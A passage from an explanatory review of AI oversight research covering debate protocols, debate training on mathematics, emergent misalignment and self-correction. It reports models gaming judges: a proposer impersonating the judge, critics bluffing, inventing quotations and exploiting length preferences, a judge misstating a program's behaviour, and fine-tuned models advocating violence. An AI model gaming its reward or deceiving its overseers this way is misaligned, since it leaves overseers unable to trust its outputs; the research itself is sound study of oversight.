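Elasky and colleagues consider 0.073, the gain with a simpler judge prompt, the more reliable figure for the first pairing. With that figure, the gains in the three successes range from about 7 to 16 points.

The difference in solve rates, the obvious measure of a capability gap, does not predict which pairings debate helps. Debate helped the larger Qwen pair, whose solve rates were 8.5 points apart, but did not help the gpt-oss pair, with a gap of 8.7 points, or the smaller Qwen pair, with a gap of 13 points.

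Another candidate is the difference between how well a model checks solutions and how well it produces them. All five debaters were better at checking, solving 60% to 74% of the problems but judging 76% to 91% of the solutions correctly. This is a weak test, though, because a critic that accepted every solution would match the proposer's solve rate without checking anything. A critic can do better than that and still be less accurate than the judge.

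Debate helped when the critic scored well above what the judge scored alone. The critic was ahead by 0.12 or more on the three pairings where debate helped. Where debate failed, the critic was level with the judge on the smaller Qwen pair and, if anything, behind on gpt-oss. The Opus and gpt-oss critics were almost equally good, at 0.74 and 0.73, but the Opus judge scored 0.62 alone and the gpt-oss judge 0.79. The tasks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a threshold on the critic's ability alone could not explain why debate helped with Opus and not with gpt-oss.

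The judge swap described earlier is better evidence because only the judge changed. Under the simpler prompt, a better judge was enough to reduce a clear gain of 0.073 to a nonsignificant 0.019 (p = 0.12). A small gain remained under the original prompt. Elasky and colleagues ran no matching experiment that changed only the debater.

Critics mainly helped by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. On the three successful pairings, the share of all verdicts that wrongly accepted a solution was 7 to 10 points lower with debate than with consultancy. One programming task was to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposed program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum,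 the judge tried three nodes with a total of 3, saw that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

### Does the judge have to check?

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The first is a better critic, and the second is a judge that treats the critic's statements as claims to check. To measure the second, they had Claude Opus review a sample of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program. On the successful pairings, judges did their own work in 88% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases after a consultancy but only 31% after a debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figure fell from 67% to 53%.

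One gpt-oss transcript shows a judge failing to check a critic's objection. A program printed 4 instead of the correct 1 for an input of zero, and the critic named that input. The judge falsely claimed in a table that the program handled zero as a special case, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

The evidence for this second condition is weaker than for the first. Judges in the successful pairings scored within three points of their critics, so they would have done about as well by copying the critic's verdict without reading the argument. The gpt-oss judge was better than its critic, so copying would have been a mistake. In each of the five pairings, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so these results don't show what happens when a good critic is paired with a judge that doesn't check.

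Checking matters more if the critic may be dishonest. The critic in this protocol is another copy of the model being supervised, so a judge that simply agrees with the critic lets that model make the decision.

Instructing a judge to check a proposer's claims does not make it able to check them. The original prompt told the judge to be suspicious of the proposer and to work through an example before deciding. Removing those instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's consultancy score by 0.08. The team had tried a simpler prompt because the judge was inventing bugs in correct programs during debates, sometimes after both debaters had described the code accurately. Removing the instructions made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because it began to garble the format of its verdicts. Kenton and colleagues also found that asking judges to reason step by step before answering made no difference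 or lowered their accuracy.

Elasky and colleagues warn that their five pairings are too few to establish a law, though they can support a hypothesis. They also could not separate the critic's advantage from general capability. On the programming problems, only one of the three pairings succeeded, and it had both the debater and the judge with the highest solve rates, so a threshold on either one's solve rate would fit the results equally well. Claude's assessments of the judges' behaviour covered only 51 to 89 transcripts for each figure, and no person checked them.

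### People and models before the same debater

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) kept the debater fixed and varied the judge much more widely. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate with three short speeches from each side, and chose again. Each human judge saw one debate.

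| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

The people started below 50% partly because the team had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the general topic. Anyone who became unsure and then guessed would have moved the average up towards 50%, so as much as half of the 16-point rise could come from doubt alone. But doubt can't explain the rise from 52.0% to 63.0% in a second group, who read the same kind of debate before discussing it together. That rise was not significant after correction (p = 0.118). A third group, who later discussed the question with two AI models, rose from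 50.5% to 54.3%. The average rise across the three groups was about ten points.

The comparison with consultancy is less secure. Accuracy among people who heard a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, so they finished nine points below the debate group after starting ten points above it. With 507 people spread over five conditions, a nine-point difference in final accuracy is within sampling error. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* offers firmer support. Its human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. But its debaters had reference sources to cite, so some of that gain may have come from evidence the judges lacked.

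### Why starting accuracy matters

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges who start near 90% have little room to improve. They also have more to lose. Suppose a debate leads a judge to abandon a share h of its right answers and to correct a share c of its wrong ones. Then

accuracy after = accuracy before × (1 − h) + (1 − accuracy before) × c

If h is 14% and c is 38%, a judge who starts at 41.3% finishes at about 58%, and one who starts at 85.3% finishes at about 79%. These match the results for people and Claude Sonnet 4, respectively. The two could therefore have responded to the debates in the same way, even though people improved by 16 points and Sonnet 4 got worse by 6. At these rates, debate helps judges who start below 73% and harms those who start above it.

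Such rates are realistic for people. In the COVID-19 experiment, human judges abandoned 12% to 20% of their right answers after a debate and corrected 33% to 62% of their wrong ones, depending on their initial confidence. A strong model's rates probably differ, because the questions it gets wrong are likely to be harder.

The calculation still helps identify judges whose starting point does not explain their results. At the same rates, GPT-5.2 would have finished at about 79%, but it reached 90.4%. Gemma-3-4B would have stayed near 73%, but it fell to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. So judges probably do differ, though not in the way that comparing people with models suggests.

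Carro and colleagues also tested the same models after instructing each to hold a true or a false belief about the general topic, which lowered initial accuracy to about 50%. GPT-4o, which had not improved when it started at 86.4%, now rose from 53.8% to 60.9% (p = 0.022), and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < 0.001). GPT-5.2, which had improved before, barely changed. The models were role-playing, and the prompt told them both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if given good reasons. Some of the differences may reflect how each model handled those competing instructions.

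The team tentatively suggests that debate works best at intermediate capability gaps. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debater to benefit, and the small open models were too far below it. GPT-5.2 is hard to fit into this account. It is newer and stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, so it should have been even closer to the debater, Opus 4.5, yet it improved. The people improved too, although the team presumes their gap was the largest of all.

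A firmer test would measure the gap between debater and judge on these particular questions. Carro and colleagues relied on general benchmark rankings and did not report how often Opus 4.5 answered correctly. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the debater knew more than each judge, which is the closest equivalent to the difference that mattered in Elasky and colleagues' study.

### A protocol that hardly needs its judge

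The gain also depends on what debate is compared with. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, a paper from a July 2026 machine-learning conference, had two different models answer expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept only the 620 cases where exactly one of them was right. In a debate, each model had to defend its first answer, while in the cooperative protocol the models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could change its answer.

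With two weak judges, average accuracy was 62.1% under the cooperative protocol and 49.2% after debate. Random guessing between the two proposed answers would have scored 50%. The weaker judge, Gemma-3-4B, scored between 41% and 52% after debate in every condition. The same model finished at 47.5% in Carro and colleagues' experiment, and Kenton and colleagues' Gemma 7B did better without debate. The three results suggest that a judge needs some minimum ability before debate can help it, although the judges all came from one family of small models.

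Debate beat the cooperative protocol when the judge was stronger, probably because cooperation makes very little use of the judge. The two cooperating models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge whose behaviour the experimenters examined, accepted their shared answer at least 99% of the time. A more capable judge can therefore add almost nothing to cooperation, but it can make better use of the arguments in a debate.

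This also means the judge offers almost no protection when both models settle on the wrong answer. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated, judges were right 56.5% of the time. Claude's own initial answers to the same questions were right 64.4% of the time, so an overseer who trusted those answers would have done better.

The finding about stronger judges rests on that one pair of models. The experimenters left out the other pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, because the judges' unaided abilities on its questions were too similar to compare. With that pair, cooperation beat debate by 21 points.

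A better judge thus made debate look better against cooperation, whereas in Elasky and colleagues' experiment it made debate look worse against consultancy. These results are compatible because a better judge raises the consultancy score but barely changes the cooperative score, which is set mostly by the two models. Debate's lead over consultancy therefore shrinks while it catches up with cooperation.

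### What a single threshold would miss

The results fit better with two requirements than with a single threshold of model strength above which debate works. The judge has to be good enough to use an argument, and the critic has to know something the judge would otherwise get wrong. Improving the judge helps meet the first requirement but eventually makes the second harder to meet, so debate could start to help as the judge improves and later stop helping.

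A null result can therefore mean that the judge was too weak or that it was already too good. A weak judge needs to be replaced or trained, while a strong one needs harder questions or a critic with more to add. It would be wrong to blame weak models for a null result when Gemini Pro 1.5 judges copies of itself, or when a model already answers nine out of ten questions correctly.

Rerunning a failed test on the next generation of models may not settle the matter either. If the debater and the judge improve by similar amounts, the debater's advantage over the judge may stay the same, and the test may fail again for the same reason. When the judges are people, mostly only the debaters improve. The closest experiment to this strengthens the debater and keeps the judge fixed. Kenton and colleagues did this on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge and found almost no effect, but none of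 their debaters was much stronger than the better of their two judges. Debate may also stop working when the gap becomes very large, because a stronger debater may be better at misleading the judge.

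## Do failures in toy settings carry over to realistic ones?

The experiments described so far used toy settings, meaning simplified tasks or small models that stand in for realistic ones. Researchers have little choice, because they need questions with known answers to tell whether a judge was right. But a method can fail in a toy setting for reasons that would not apply in a realistic one.

In a toy setting, the model may already solve the task without help, which leaves little for an oversight protocol to improve. Experimenters can leave room for improvement by handicapping the model, for example by cutting its reasoning short, but a critic with the same handicap may miss mistakes it would otherwise catch. Hiding a text from the judge gives the debaters more knowledge than the judge but not more ability. It also makes the result depend on how well they choose quotations, a skill that would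 hardly matter in a debate about algebra. If an effect depends on training, poor training data can keep a capable model from showing it.

### Training debaters on mathematics

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models, but most of the tests above measured whether debates between finished models helped a judge. Training adds the danger of reward hacking, in which a model that learns from a judge's scores may find ways to raise them without doing the task better.

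Two teams studied this in 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) Wells and colleagues trained a smaller open model on easier problems and got a less encouraging result.

Both teams used the same basic game, in which a proposer wrote a solution, a critic responded, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. One model learned to play both proposer and critic, and the critic gained whatever the proposer lost.

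Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, on problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions. They limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a little under 600 words). The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and the Qwen model itself in others. Solutions became more accurate during training. With the weaker judge, debate did better than training without a critic but worse than training on the true answers.

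The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, regardless of its quality. In the longer version of the game, it first agreed with the proposer, then attacked the solution in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. As a result, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. This also happened with the Qwen judge, though more slowly than with Llama. These results come from a single random seed, so another run might have gone differently.

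Kenton and colleagues used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Their debater was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The debater solved slightly fewer at first but soon solved more. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the proposer and critic were each rewarded by their share of the votes. If the proposer won six votes, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Critics were penalized for writing more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

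A proposer trained without a critic learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while the accuracy of its solutions peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy levelled off after its peak and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The team measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

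MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 69 of them and 28 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 71%, but its MCC is only 0.14 because it accepts nearly everything.

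Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the true answers supplied the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

That percentage is less certain than the two-point gain, because the 77.3% ceiling comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of the interval reported for that run, the same gain would close about two-thirds of the gap. The gain comes from comparing four debate runs with three runs without a critic. The team estimates a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

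The debate runs also trained more slowly. To keep the game stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch was used to train the proposer to write solutions. A proposer that learns more slowly will take longer to find a judge's weaknesses, so slower training, rather than the critic, may explain part of why the judge stayed reliable for longer. However, when the team played earlier and later versions of the two players against each other, both players seemed to have largely stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training. If debate had merely delayed the reward hacking, the proposer should have kept finding new tricks.

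The benefit of debate appeared only during training. A judge-accuracy test on the untrained model could have missed it, because the collapse that debate prevented had not yet begun. Substitutes for training that take less compute may also mislead. In an experiment cited by Kenton and colleagues, Gould and colleagues generated up to 20 answers and kept the best, as a stand-in for training. Adding a critic helped, but optimising the critic added little. However, they used only ten programming questions, too few to rule out a useful gain from a better critic. In the Gemini experiments, preliminary runs with an untrained critic did no better than runs without one.

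### Were the easier problems to blame?

Kenton and colleagues call the difficulty of the problems a key difference between the studies. The Qwen model had largely mastered MATH before training began, both at solving problems and at judging solutions, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues had to restrict its reasoning. They don't claim to have shown that this difference caused the different results, and the studies differed in many other ways.

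| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Debater | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debater's own model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | MATH, largely mastered | Harder, about a third unsolved at the start |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | No comparable limit |
| Length of critique | At most 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
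| Fine-tuning | Partial | All of the model's weights |
| Judge during training | Rejected more correct solutions | Stayed reliable for much longer |

Easy problems could plausibly encourage a critic to be dishonest, because an honest critic can win only when a solution is wrong. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, an honest critic can earn at most 0.05 per solution on average, and the other 0.95 is available only by getting correct solutions rejected. Harder problems reduce this incentive but don't remove it. If the proposer is right two-thirds of the time, as the Gemini model nearly was at the start, two-thirds of the possible reward still comes from misleading the judge, and that share grows as the proposer improves.

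The failure that Wells and colleagues had seen also occurred in the Gemini experiments, despite a stronger model, unsolved problems and unrestricted reasoning. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy then collapsed. The Gemini team had to cap the critiques as well, and it now regards a critic that hacks the judge as the probable default.

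This makes the word limit a better-supported explanation than the difficulty of the problems, since the critic exploited the judge on hard problems too until the team added the limit. But it may not be the whole explanation, because the judge in the Qwen experiment was also weaker, and no one has tried a 100-word limit there. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and restricting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic bluffed, invented quotations and easily swayed it. Giving the proposer a rebuttal made the judge more reliable, and accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate under the stronger judge. Measuring how much each factor contributes would require an experiment that varies them separately.

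Whether the Qwen result counts as a failure depends on what debate training is for. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to deploy only the proposer's first answer, so they accept a critic that lies provided the answers improve. Wells and colleagues had some success by that standard. A harsh critic need not spoil training if it lowers all solutions' scores by a similar amount, because better attempts still score higher than worse ones. But once the critic wins nearly every time, all attempts score close to zero and there is little left to learn from. This may be why accuracy rose in one experiment and collapsed in the uncapped version of the other.

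The failure in the easier setting carried over to the uncapped Gemini runs, so it wasn't just a product of easy problems and a small model. It also didn't prove that debate training cannot work, because a change to the rules contained it.

The more realistic experiment is still a toy in some respects. Each problem has a final answer that software can check, and the debater and judge come from the same family of models. A 150-word cap might also do more harm in a debate about a long research report, where a critic could need several pages to explain a subtle error.

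### When better data removed a null result

A clearer case of a misleading null result comes from research on emergent misalignment, which is a type of misbehaviour, not an oversight method. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it after fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity.

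Fine-tuning on insecure code had much less effect on smaller open models. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families only the versions specialised for programming became broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found a consistent effect in two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. These results might suggest that small models cannot generalise from bad code to bad behaviour.

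In 2025, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports instead of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found these three datasets more effective than insecure code, and the resulting answers more coherent. Coherence matters because researchers usually count an answer as emergent misalignment only if an AI judge scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Nonsensical answers from a small model are therefore not counted.

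Chua and colleagues, cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, found that Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but about 42% of its answers were misaligned after training on harmful medical data. The model was the same both times, so a lack of capability can't explain the null result with code.

Researchers disagree about why training on incorrect advice causes more misalignment than training on insecure code. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as programming exercises and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The programming versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, misalignment spread more readily to prompts that called for the same kind of task as the training data, such as giving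 advice, than to prompts on the same topic. Tests of emergent misalignment mostly ask open-ended questions, which look more like requests for advice than like programming exercises. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that incorrect advice affected GPT-4o more than insecure code did, but it attributes the difference to how the advice was generated, not to anything about code itself.

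Better data seems to have lowered the level of capability at which misalignment appears, but model size still made a difference. In the experiment by Chua and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 gave misaligned answers at most 9% of the time after medical training. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.90 between model size and misalignment after medical fine-tuning, compared with 0.67 for code. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind misalignment research, cites rates below 10% for Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models that Turner and colleagues trained on the extreme-sports data.

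Whether emergent misalignment appears can also depend on how long the model is trained. In one run by Schreiber and Goldstein, DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the largest open models at 671 billion parameters, had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps but showed no detectable emergent misalignment. It became misaligned later in the run, so a team that stopped at step 8 would have reported a null result.

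Comparisons between studies are less reliable than these comparisons within a study. Domingues and colleagues point out that reported rates depend on the questions, the AI judge and the scoring thresholds. The eight most commonly used questions came from the original study, whose authors picked them because they produced interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein report much lower rates on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

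### What a toy failure can establish

A single failure, even in a small model, refutes a claim that something always happens. Wells and colleagues showed that rewarding a critic for winning does not by itself make it honest. Tests on stronger models can't undo that counterexample, though they may show that it is rare.

Another example comes from research on emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues had argued that models trained on different harmful datasets represent misalignment as a similar direction in their activations. Li and colleagues tested this on the open model Olmo-3.1-32B. The directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. When the team removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, it became more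 misaligned. The claim still holds for datasets in similar formats, but not in general.

Claims that something is possible are much harder to refute this way. The Qwen result could not rule out that some set of rules would keep a critic in check. Similarly, although insecure code produced no misalignment in Qwen3-32B, another dataset might.

A failure in a toy setting is stronger evidence about realistic settings when its cause is likely to be present there too. For example, rewarding a critic for every solution it rejects gives it an incentive to attack correct ones, whatever the model or subject. A failure caused by a 768-token limit on reasoning is weaker evidence, because later experimenters can remove the limit.

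A failure is also more informative when the toy setting was easier for the method than the real one would be. Kenton and colleagues ran one such test, using the true answers to train a critic. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Real overseers would not have the true answers, so slow progress even with this advantage suggests that knowing the truth will not be enough for a critic to persuade a judge like this one. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too noisy, in which case a better judge might help more than a better critic.

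## Did self-critique fail only because the models were weak?

In self-critique, the model that wrote an answer reviews it and then keeps or revises it, whereas in debate a critic and a judge examine the answer. Researchers call self-critique *intrinsic self-correction* when the model gets no outside help, such as test results or a hint that it was wrong. The gain is accuracy after the review minus accuracy before it.

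*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known null result, and the "Yet" in its title limits the claim to models of that time. Some later models have corrected themselves successfully, but they differ from the earlier ones in more than strength.

### Better critics, harder answers

A year earlier, OpenAI researchers had reported more hopeful results in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). They fine-tuned five models of differing capability to summarise one aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is a video game. People who saw the best model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. In summaries that other people had written to be misleading, they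 found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without critiques.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, but those summaries were also harder to criticise. People found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries and in fewer than 70% of the best models'. Some of that difference reflects better summaries, but even among summaries with a known flaw, models were less likely to produce a helpful critique when a larger model had written the summary.

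If critics improve more slowly than answers become harder to fault, a supervisor will miss more mistakes with each new generation of models. Critics improved faster in this experiment, but Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect this always to happen.

Large models also improved their summaries when asked, while small ones made little or no progress. This fits the view that self-critique's failure depended on model capability. However, writing eight summaries and keeping the best worked about as well as revising one using a critique.

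### The 2023 null result

Huang and colleagues asked four models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again, for up to two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts). In every case, accuracy was lower after two rounds than it was for the first answers.

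| Model | Questions | First answer | After two unaided rounds | When the correct answer decided when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
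| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 90.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 83.0% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 36.5% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 36.5% | not tested |

The last column shows why some earlier studies found gains. Their experimenters checked each answer against the correct one and stopped as soon as the model was right. Under that rule the model revises only wrong answers, so revision can't lower its score, and even guessing again at random would raise it.

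Another positive result for self-correction came from a poor first prompt. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original instructions did not clearly require all of them. The review step pointed out the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the initial texts covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered coverage to 75.1%.

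The evidence that self-critique doesn't help is weaker for the stronger models. GPT-4-Turbo lost three questions out of 200 in one comparison and two in the other, which could easily be chance. GPT-4 had answered only nine of its 200 GSM8K questions wrongly, so self-critique could correct at most nine answers and could spoil the other 191.

The formula given earlier for judges who change their minds after a debate also applies to self-revision, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses a version of it. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, revision helps only when the model corrects wrong answers at more than a/(1 − a) times the rate at which it spoils right ones. That threshold is 1.5 times for a model that starts at 60% and 19 times for one that starts at 95%. Llama 3.1 70B started at 89% on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. It corrected 35% of its wrong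 answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but it still lost about a percentage point because its initial accuracy was so high.

So self-correction on the same questions is a harder test for a stronger model. Even if the model gets better at spotting its mistakes, self-critique could still produce no measurable improvement in its answers.

### What training changed

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that training could reverse the result without a larger model. Before training, a second attempt lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4% on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset.

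Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first trains the model to give good second answers while keeping its first answers close to the original model's. This prevents a shortcut in which the model puts everything into its first answer and then repeats it. The second stage trains both attempts together, and gives the second attempt the reward

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If α were 2, correcting a mistake would earn 3, keeping a right answer would earn 1, and spoiling a right answer would cost 2.

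After training, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. Before training, it had fallen by 11.2 points between attempts, so the change improved by the 15.6 points that the paper reports. Most of the improvement came from the model changing right answers to wrong ones less often, which fell from 15.8% to 1.4% of all problems. The share of problems it corrected rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

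The scheme also rewards the first attempt with r₁, so for any α above 1 it gives a higher total reward for a mistake followed by a correction than for two right answers. A model could learn to get its first answer wrong on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus.

The training had to reward correction specifically. Reinforcement learning on single answers raised the first-attempt score to 61.8%, but second attempts still scored 2.4 points lower.

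Training can also make a model better at criticising other answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors hid subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then rated critiques of the altered programs. OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. Larger models missed fewer of the hidden bugs, and so did models with this training. A rough extrapolation suggests that a model without the training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT. However, the hidden bugs resembled those in the training data, so the advantage may be smaller on ordinary mistakes.

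### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent results depend heavily on the task. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models and found that asking them to revise their answers lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. The prompts and settings varied between models, so the counts are only a rough guide.

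Some of the gains may not be corrections. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, the largest gain on that test that Zhang highlights. But Llama 2 70B, from the previous generation, had scored 62% with its first answers in 2023. The newer model's low starting score is probably partly due to answers that the software could not read or that ended too early.

*The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated format repairs from content changes. For two frontier models, between 22% and 49% of first answers were malformed, depending on the test. When both the first and second answers were readable, the content changed in at most 2.7% of cases, and the helpful and harmful changes cancelled out.

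The clearest gains come from tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) asked five newer models for true-or-false values that satisfy logical formulas. Finding such values is hard, but a model can check them one clause at a time. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the formulas.

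On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, only two of the five models improved significantly. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, which was not significant, and it abandoned about three-quarters of the answers it initially got right. That looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes.

Open-ended judgement remains difficult for frontier models. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had five of them choose between an AI agent's research plan and a version based on a senior researcher's correction. Letting the models reconsider did not consistently improve accuracy, and they sometimes dropped the better plan and returned to the original error. The team selected cases on which models' answers varied, so the scores are weak evidence of how well models judge research decisions in general.

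### Size, training and computation

Size matters among the smallest models. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the smallest Gemma 3 model, with one billion parameters, spoiled nearly as many answers to logic puzzles as it corrected, and revision worked much better for larger models in the family. Beyond the smallest models, the evidence that size helps is mixed. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three models and found that the most accurate one, a DeepSeek model that got 94% of its first answers right, corrected only 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8%. A strong model's few remaining errors are probably the hardest to fix, and a comparison of three models from different developers can't isolate the effect of size.

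Some apparent successes of self-critique are due to extra computation, because revising an answer takes more computation than answering once. A fair test compares self-critique with other methods that use the same amount. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for a method in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticise one another's answers, with no separate judge. The copies scored 83.0% on GSM8K after nine responses in total, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%. Stav and colleagues included no such baseline, so some of their gains might also have come from extra attempts.

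SCoRe passed this test. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent answers gained 7.4 points, while using half of the solutions as first answers and half as revisions of them gained 10.5. This result and the reversal in Gemini 1.5 Flash make training the best-supported of the three explanations, at least for mathematics problems whose answers software can check.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, combine training with extra computation. They often visibly reconsider their answers, but this doesn't show that revision makes them accurate. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first candidate answer in the reasoning of eight such models with their final answer, and concluded that the first attempt matters. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Much of their advantage may therefore come from better first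 attempts. Reinforcement learning on single answers also improved first attempts in Gemini 1.5 Flash.

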